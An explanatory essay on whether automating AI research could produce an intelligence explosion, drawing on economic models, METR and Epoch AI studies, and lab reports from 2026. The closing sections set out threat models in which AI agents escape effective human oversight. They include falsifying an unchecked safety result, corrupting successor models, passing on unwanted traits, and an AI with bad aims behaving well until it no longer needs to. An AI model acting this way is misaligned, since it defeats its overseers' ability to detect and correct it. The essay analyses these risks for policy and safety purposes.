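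They assembled figures on staff, salaries and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek (a Chinese lab) from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, one per company per year. When they measured compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

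The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to salaries and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at that size rose faster than salaries, and labs didn't cut back on such experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make their second result badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, which is hard to reconcile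 with their assumption.

The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. One reason to think they don't, according to Forethought, is that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. On the other side, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. A lab that could run only small experiments might therefore have underrated it.

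More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But if labs used those savings to build even larger frontier models, a near-frontier experiment would take up as much of their compute as before.

A compute bottleneck might still allow a dangerous acceleration. Davidson's article *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and compute are slightly poor substitutes. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times. That rules out an endless acceleration, but at that pace a lab would make a year's worth of current progress in about 12 days, at least until new ideas became much harder to find.

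### Data and stubborn tasks

Chan and colleagues discuss three other obstacles: data, tasks that AI can't do, and work that simply takes a long time.

Data may matter less for AI research than for other fields. People will struggle to write useful examples for AI systems more capable than themselves, but models can also learn from their own scored attempts. An AI researcher can change some training code, run it and see whether it works better. In biology, feedback from real experiments is slower, noisier and more expensive. An AI might therefore become superhuman at improving AI well before it is superhuman at curing diseases.

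But some researchers think that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. If so, a million AI researchers who only redesign algorithms would achieve less than past trends suggest. They would also have to produce better data, for example by building new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. They may be able to do this, but a lab can probably gain only once from removing bad text from a training set.

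The evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation can lead to an explosion despite these bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else down.

AI might also speed up only some kinds of improvement, and these might soon run out. For example, if code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI gets better at the other kinds of improvement.

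### The time between rounds

Extra researchers don't shorten a three-month training run, but a lab can keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. In Forethought's example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient, so the lab could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute.

Ord examines what happens if the time needed for one round of the loop, which he calls the "generation time", can't keep getting shorter. The equation for *A* leaves out generation time because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery instantly made every AI researcher better. In reality, improvements come in steps. If each round takes three months, there are only four in a year, and finite gains from each round can't add up to infinite progress in that time.

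Progress could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrank towards zero fast enough to keep their total length finite. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the one before, never add up to more than 24 months, however many there are. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4...) also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

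Ord thinks it's very unlikely that labs could shorten the rounds indefinitely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while labs replace human researchers with faster AIs, then settle at a much higher but steady percentage rate, and then level off as it approaches some limit.

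The paper's 17-month example has this problem. By the ninth doubling, the software improves twofold about every two weeks, so it would double around six times during a three-month training run. A lab would have to train much faster by then, or get most of its gains from methods that don't require a new training run.

If Ord's argument is right, the most extreme outcome is less likely, but the loop could still be dangerous. He points out that even if automation only made everything happen ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

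Ord's mathematics also implies that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a short stretch of data without strong assumptions, because whether growth explodes depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, progress would accelerate forever without ever reaching an infinite value, even though a growth rate that keeps rising does lead to infinity in the standard equation. Ord suggests requiring labs to report how long each round of the loop takes.

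### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The equation for *r* applies to a lab that has already automated everything. Cunningham and eight other economists asked whether partial automation is enough to start "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as a state in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues consider this state necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

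The test compares the research effort an improvement requires with the research effort it adds. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. They estimate that, with the same compute, a model needs algorithms about 15% more efficient to gain one point. In recent years, research inputs (including compute) and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so it takes about 15% more research effort to make algorithms 15% more efficient. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher raises the lab's research effort by at least 15%.

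Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At 15% per point, staff would have become about nine times as productive.

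This is the best available check on whether an explosion has begun, but it's rough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and even a correct figure would overstate the rise in research effort, because labour is only one input. Correcting these errors would put the result further below the threshold.

Other uncertainties could lower the threshold. The 15% assumes that the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*, is exactly 1. If it were 1.5, near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be about 10%, and the reported gains would almost reach it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and each point probably adds more now than it did in early 2025. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

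An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests one reason the loop might weaken. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns also diminished, but much more slowly. If AI agents generally find the easy improvements and then get stuck, running more of them won't help much. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one task, and a better model might not get stuck at the same point.

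Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the ability to improve algorithms, which is all the loop needs, from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but much more slowly at work that is hard to score. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration in all kinds of work. It would give society more time in some areas, but not in computer security, where AI can test its own attacks.

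Outside these models, hardware won't stay fixed. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these lead to better AI. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop, progress can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone. The economic loop is slower because it requires building data centres. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States after local opposition.

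### Three harms and three priorities

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, but they warn of three harms. First, new dangers could arrive before society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, for example, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Second, developers could lose control of AI systems they no longer understand or supervise properly. Third, a state, company or branch of government with far better AI than the others could escape the checks on its power. Chan and colleagues propose three corresponding priorities for policymakers, who should first find out how far labs have automated their research, perhaps by requiring standard reports on matters such as how labs divide spending between people,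 experiments and AI labour. Outsiders need these figures to estimate *r*. Governments should also develop ways to slow and steer automated research, while guarding against rules that would let them hold back every company except a favoured one. Finally, they should prepare emergency plans, legal limits on their own use of AI, and defences against its misuse before an explosion begins, because these safeguards can take years to establish.

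## Autumn 2026: evidence that automation has not yet sped up progress much

The economists' test in September suggested that AI wasn't yet adding enough to research for the feedback loop to sustain itself. A month later, Google DeepMind reported something similar about its own work in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published for the release of a new frontier model. The company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process of improving a model rather than one part of it, such as coding. It also found that AI is taking over some parts of the process while people remain involved.

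By autumn 2026, AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

The 88% figure doesn't measure how much time people spent, which is what matters for speed. If people spent as long as they used to on each of those changes and no time on the other 12%, the same staff could make only about 14% more changes (1 ÷ 0.88). But steering an agent usually takes less time than writing the code, so the real gain could be much larger.

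AI may have contributed to DeepMind's progress even though the index held steady. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply part of the increase. Without it, DeepMind's progress might have slowed. The finding does count against the claim that AI was already making the company's progress faster. But it is the company's judgement of itself, and Google has a reason to prefer this answer, because its safety rules set a threshold at the point where a model makes AI progress substantially faster than before.

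On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. AI systems now help its researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and debug later models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this loop runs without people.

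The two accounts may both be true. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) points out that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to the next model. In that sense, AI can be a major factor in a model's quality while overall progress continues at its old rate. The interview also covers models released after the October report. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, though, because they were variants of one generation and a company can prepare several together. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the index, so the October report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

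### Amdahl's law

AI can write nearly all of a lab's code without speeding up the lab very much. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, explained the general principle in 1967, when he argued that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. The rule now has his name:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the work being accelerated, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 60 of them ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 46 hours, which is about 2.2 times faster overall.

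| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times |

In the first row, making the AI ten times better hardly helps, because the 40 hours of human work take up most of the time. If writing code takes a fifth of the time needed for a typical improvement, even writing it instantly would get the improvement done only 1.25 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to things like waiting for training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try.

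The law also means that today's modest speed-ups are a poor guide to the future, because most of the gain in the right-hand column comes late, when AI takes over the last few slow tasks.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the lab keeps doing the same mix of work, which is not quite realistic. When code takes little time to write, researchers may run a quick experiment instead of debating for a week whether it would work, so some of the slow work disappears. But the slow work may also grow, because somebody has to review all the new code. If the 40 hours in the example became 50, the project would take 56 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.8.

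### Why people misjudge their own speed

The labs' largest productivity figures come from asking staff, and METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to be careful with those figures. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with AI built in, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

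Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code, but they spent more than the time saved on writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output.

A programmer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so nothing corrects a wrong impression. Typing less may also feel like working faster. Outside experts were wrong too. Economists and machine-learning researchers had both predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the time.

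The slowdown result is out of date because it came from early-2025 tools, which could do much less unaided than current ones. In newer data that METR (2026) reported in February, programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both results included no saving. These numbers probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI presumably helps most on those tasks. METR decided to change the design because a randomized trial can't measure tasks that participants withhold.

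People may have kept overestimating their speed with AI after it stopped slowing them down. In the 2025 trial, programmers thought a task that would take 100 minutes without AI was taking them 80 minutes with it, when it was taking 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers were equally mistaken when they reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, their true gain was about 2.7-fold. The error could be larger or smaller for people who use agents all day, but an error of the size METR measured would fall far short of explaining the whole reported gain.

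### Two rejected papers and ten proofs

Coding trials also don't test whether AI can do the research itself. In the summer of 2026 a group from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions tested this with a method they call "shadow evaluation". According to Clark's AI research newsletter (*Import AI 467*), the group gives the central question of a good unpublished paper to an agent with plenty of resources. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't have learned the answer in training and can't look it up.

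The group used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the training data of a model that works on tables. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). They criticized both for poorly motivated data and experiments, no new contribution and impenetrable writing. The agent had solved the engineering problems, but it committed very early to a narrow set of ideas, made little use of feedback on its experimental design and struggled to abandon an approach that wasn't working.

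Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were judging an AI's attempt at a question they had already answered themselves. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions. But the scores were low even for rejected papers, and the reviewers found the same faults in two unrelated subjects. The labs have since released stronger models, which might write more clearly but still stick with their first idea, the more serious fault for research.

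Clark notes that in Anthropic's April project on using a weak model to supervise a strong one, a person had to give some of the agents particularly good research directions to start from. Without that help, the agents made some progress but did not explore enough creative ideas to improve the result dramatically.

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports on another test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The early answer is no.

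AI's record in mathematics makes it hard to attribute all this to a general lack of creativity. Around the time of the shadow evaluation, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote that he felt the importance of these problems "in my bones". AI systems proved more famous results in the following months.

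These problems suited agents better than the NeurIPS questions for two reasons. People had already stated them precisely and agreed that they mattered, and a proof is either right or wrong, so an agent can try many approaches and easily discard the failures. In the personas study, the agent had to decide what to measure, which data to use and whether the result was interesting, and no automatic check could detect a bad choice.

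MirrorCode, a programming test from Epoch AI and METR, shows the same advantage. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, but it can run the original to get the correct output for any input. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI and METR estimate would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

Clark thinks the ten proofs can be read either as early signs of creative intuition or as AI solving very hard problems in directions that people had set. Even if the second reading is right, AI may be able to speed up AI research, because much of the work at a lab, such as making training code run faster without changing its results, is closer to MirrorCode than to the personas study. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup then depends on how much time the open-ended decisions take.

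### A different result at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the main evidence that progress has already sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

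They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of their case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

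When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or that its models may be less closely tuned to standard tests than other companies' models. It's also possible that some labs have sped up and others haven't, which would fit Google's report.

People disagree partly because they look at different models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the company's unreleased models are included. Outsiders who can't see such models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

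AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of AI capability, but the arrival of reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models, best explained the pattern. On a graph, the effect of a new training method that people invented can look much like a feedback loop.

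METR tried to separate these causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, whereas Google gave compute as one reason for Argon's high score. METR thinks other causes unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

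If Anthropic used to make 100 units of progress a year and now makes 200, AI would account for 80 of the extra 100. The company would still make 120 without AI, so AI is making it about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. If AI accounts for the same share of the 1.4-fold speedup across all developers, it is making them about 1.3 times as fast.

METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up therefore seems to come from people working with AI. This fits the rejected papers, because a researcher who can choose the question and recognise a dead end provides much of what the agent lacked.

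Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed information includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need in order to check the conclusion. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a finding. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and noted that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access.

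The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. Because they started out sceptical, their conclusion deserves somewhat more weight than a lab's own announcement.

### Just under two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of past progress in one year. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from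 one of the indicators in the private version.

The data are too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2.03, and the danger is the same at both values. But a company that has to decide whether it has crossed a threshold will usually find a way to conclude from an estimate just below the threshold that it hasn't crossed it yet.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' review and Anthropic's policy, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

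By November, the claim that automation had not sped up progress much rested mainly on what Google reported about itself and on tests of whether agents could do research alone. It no longer fit the best available evidence about Anthropic. But a doubling is still far from an intelligence explosion, and neither company has shown that the pace will keep rising.

### Forecasts of full automation

In May 2026 Jack Clark put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at 60%. He relied mostly on how quickly AI had learned the separate skills involved. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of his argument, lists several of them:

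- **Reproducing published results.** CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the findings. The best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
- **Building machine-learning systems.** MLE-Bench consists of 75 past competitions in which people trained models to solve a set problem. AI did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of them when the test came out, and in 64.4% by February 2026.
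- **Working for longer.** METR's time horizon had reached about 12 hours, and Clark cited forecasts of 100 hours by the end of 2026.

The first two tests measure the work AI was already best at, where someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can score the answer. They are good evidence that AI will do most of the engineering by 2028, but weaker evidence that it will do everything. Clark had said in May that much depended on whether AI could have creative insights. That summer, he wrote that the shadow evaluation was a sign that full automation could come later. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has seen more of the evidence than most forecasters and has a large financial interest in the subject.

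Others expect it sooner. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

A simple check gives a similar date. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI could mostly complete under supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, or five percentage points a month. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about November 2027. But the line rests on only two points, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest. Even at 100%, people would still supervise and correct the work, and they might make every important decision.

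Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that events are running several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose, since *AI 2027* describes the speed of algorithmic progress inside a fictional company, while METR measured scores on tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding doesn't show how large that acceleration would be, and Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered.

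OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher falls between these dates, but it is a goal rather than a forecast. The company also says the world should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in September that AI had helped build its successors for years in supporting roles, and that attempts to have models train and improve new ones had so far brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

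Forecasters will also find it harder to check their predictions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned on 20 November that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. For example, METR has too few 100-hour tasks to show whether any model has reached the 100-hour time horizon forecast for the end of 2026. That forecast seemed easy to test in May, but we may never know whether it was correct.

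## 2026: how the present concern differs from the older fear of fast takeoff

A lab could automate all of its research by 2028 without setting off a fast takeoff. People often treat automated research and fast takeoff as one event, partly because they use the same words for both. When Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in 2025, participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" almost interchangeably. All but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it were the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about when and how quickly it would happen.

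The study's own definitions may have encouraged this. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in AI capabilities that at some point sustains itself and no longer needs people. Participants who feared only the fast progress, or only the absence of people, had no separate term for their concern. The definition of AI that automates research was much looser, covering any system that could contribute meaningfully to frontier models, a standard AlphaEvolve arguably met in May 2025. So when most participants named automated research as a severe risk, some may have been thinking of a lab full of capable agents and others of a runaway superintelligence.

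Published work is no more consistent. Whitfill and Wu apply "recursive self-improvement" to any use of AI to speed up AI research. *Lossy self-improvement*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes it as a closed loop that leads to an intelligence explosion. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that the companies use the term both loosely and strictly. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes a "takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D", although takeoff in the usual sense starts at about the point when AI R&D becomes fully automated.

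Recursive self-improvement began years ago by the loosest of these definitions and hasn't happened by the strictest. Someone who hears that it has begun may wrongly conclude that an intelligence explosion is under way, and a critic who shows that an explosion is unlikely may wrongly believe that this also answers the worry about oversight. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the field to explorers who have a single name for all the islands of Hawaii. One name is good enough from far away, but the explorers need to tell the islands apart as they get close.

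### The two arguments side by side

The middle column of this table describes the classic version of the fear, in which one system pulls ahead of everyone.

| | Fast takeoff | AI-assisted development |
|---|---|---|
| What does the improving | One AI that rewrites its own code | Thousands of agents, and the people who direct them, in a company's research pipeline |
| What must be true for harm | An AI becomes far more capable than people, and it or its owner has bad aims | People can't notice or correct what goes wrong, or society can't adapt in time |
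| How fast it must go | Days to months | Any speed, for lost oversight; faster than institutions can respond, for the rest |
| What people can measure beforehand | Very little, because the AI may look unimpressive until shortly before | AI's share of the work, agent hours, the amount of human review, the pace of progress |
| Where it happens | Possibly anywhere with a computer | A few companies' data centres, often with unreleased models |
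| Main remedies | Solve alignment before anyone builds the AI | Human review, monitoring, outside inspection, reporting and a way to slow down |

Most of these differences come from the way labs build frontier models. A model's abilities lie in a huge number of weights, and nobody knows how to make it much more intelligent by editing them directly. Agents instead change the code, data and tests for a successor, which the lab then has to train. Training takes chips, electricity and weeks or months, and it leaves records. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario could grow overnight by seizing other people's computers. An agent in a lab has to get its change into a training run that someone approves, which gives people many chances to step in. The present fear is that people will stop using those chances because reading the agents' work takes too long.

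The newer argument also assumes much less about what AI can do. A classic takeoff requires an AI that can defeat humanity, whereas an agent of roughly human ability working in a lab could do great damage by falsifying one safety result that nobody checks. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, writes that reaching recursive self-improvement isn't dangerous in itself, and that the fear is of AI agents going wrong without human control. But the newer argument assumes more about human failure, since a lab that keeps its reviews thorough is much safer than one that doesn't, even if agents do the same share of the work in both.

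Labs can now measure much that Bostrom could only guess at, but they mostly measure how much work AI does and how fast models improve. None of these measurements shows whether the agents have the right aims, which was also the central unknown in the older argument.

The two concerns differ most in their remedies. Mandatory reports on how far a lab has automated its research were a popular idea among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed. Such reports could work well against a danger that builds up over years in a few known companies, but they would do almost nothing about an AI that went from unimpressive to superintelligent in a week, because that could happen between one quarterly report and the next.

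### Automation and speed, varied separately

The difference matters only if, in practice, one can happen without the other. Clymer and colleagues thought this was possible, writing that the threshold for rapid improvement "may but need not coincide with research automation". The table below shows the four combinations. "Strong acceleration" means that a lab makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years at today's pace.

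| | Strong acceleration | Little acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does most of the research** | Lost oversight, secrecy, a society that can't keep up, and possibly a permanent lead for one lab | Lost oversight and secrecy |
| **People do most of the research** | A society that can't keep up, and sudden abilities that surprise the developers | Misuse, accidents and bad aims in models that people built |

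Automation and strong acceleration are each more dangerous when combined with the other. Suppose a lab used to produce a new model every six months and spent six weeks testing it. At ten times the pace, a new model would arrive every 18 days, so the lab would have produced two more models before it finished testing the first. It could shorten the tests or let AI run them, but either choice would reduce human oversight. Slowing down would also put the lab at a greater disadvantage, because pausing for a month while its rival continued would leave it behind by what used to be ten months of progress.

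Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the effect on governments by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People don't think any faster, so it is as if everyone were awake only an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison covers all technology, but faster AI research wouldn't speed up all of it equally. Forethought expects smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

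AI could do nearly all of the research while progress continues at today's pace, if ideas keep getting harder to find or agents spend most of their time waiting for chips. Interconnects predicts something similar, with real self-improvement but no fast takeoff. The lab would again have six months between models, and governments would have time to pass laws. But in five years the lab would train ten models, each built and tested largely by earlier ones. The extra time would help only if people used it to check the work. Scribner notes a finding that some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data, and this can happen even when models are developed slowly.

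Secret development doesn't require a fast takeoff either. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track the models that labs used internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators internal access, but on terms the companies set. Employees are another check on a lab, because thousands of researchers know what it is building and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. In a lab with fifty people and a hundred thousand AI agents, far fewer people would be able to do this.

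A lab that keeps the best research model to itself also gains an advantage over everyone else. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work and give everyone else access to it. Another lab could still advance the frontier by using the model to build a better one, although Howard argued that the frontier would by definition stand still. But the proposal does address the first lab's advantage, which exists with or without an intelligence explosion.

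An automated lab working at today's pace is still considerably safer than one working ten times as fast. A lab with a six-month lead would probably stay about six months ahead, so permanent dominance is less likely. If staff discover that a model has been corrupting its successors, they have time to trace the fault and go back to an older model, provided they have kept enough expertise to do so.

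Progress can also speed up without AI doing any of the research. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 13.5 a year, with compute accounting for about 58% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If investors paid for compute to grow 20-fold a year instead, effective compute would grow about 1.6 times as fast on the same scale.

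A new method could have a larger effect. Clymer and colleagues describe "recursive learning", in which a model, following a procedure that people designed, learns from training data it produces and so gets better at producing it. In the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models, including deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. He argues that even if AI needs another such discovery, it may not be far from human level.

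Society could fall behind a sudden advance of this kind, just as it could with automated research. The researchers would at least know what they had changed and could explain it to a regulator, though they wouldn't understand the network very well. The labs' measures of automation would give no warning, since Anthropic's figure could stay at 26% throughout.

AI could do serious harm even without much automation or acceleration. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, didn't depend on AI having sped up research. Progress could also be fast with little acceleration. If time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, as they have since 2023, they will grow about sevenfold a year.

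### What the newer concern borrows

The most extreme version of the present concern, in which progress keeps accelerating through many doublings, still depends on *r* being above 1 once limits on compute are taken into account. Good left out this premise in 1965. The labs' records don't establish it, because the share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

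Automating AI research does not necessarily speed up the whole project. AI does each task much faster than people do, but the project may still have to wait for experiments. People still tend to assume that automation will make research faster. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that as AI does more of the research "it gets faster, because AI operates just much, much more quickly" than people do.

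Forethought makes this argument more carefully. Cheaper models and additional chips increase the AI labour available for research about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If the two were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large by the end. This is a strong reason to expect some acceleration, but whether it continues depends on *r* and on how far labour can replace compute.

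Some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously expect a less abrupt one than Bostrom described. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs. A 20% chance of a decade's progress in a year would be alarming, but that pace would still be much slower than a takeoff lasting hours or days.

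The newer concern also includes Bostrom's warning that an AI with bad aims might behave well until it no longer had to. The experiments on o3 gave a new reason to worry about this.

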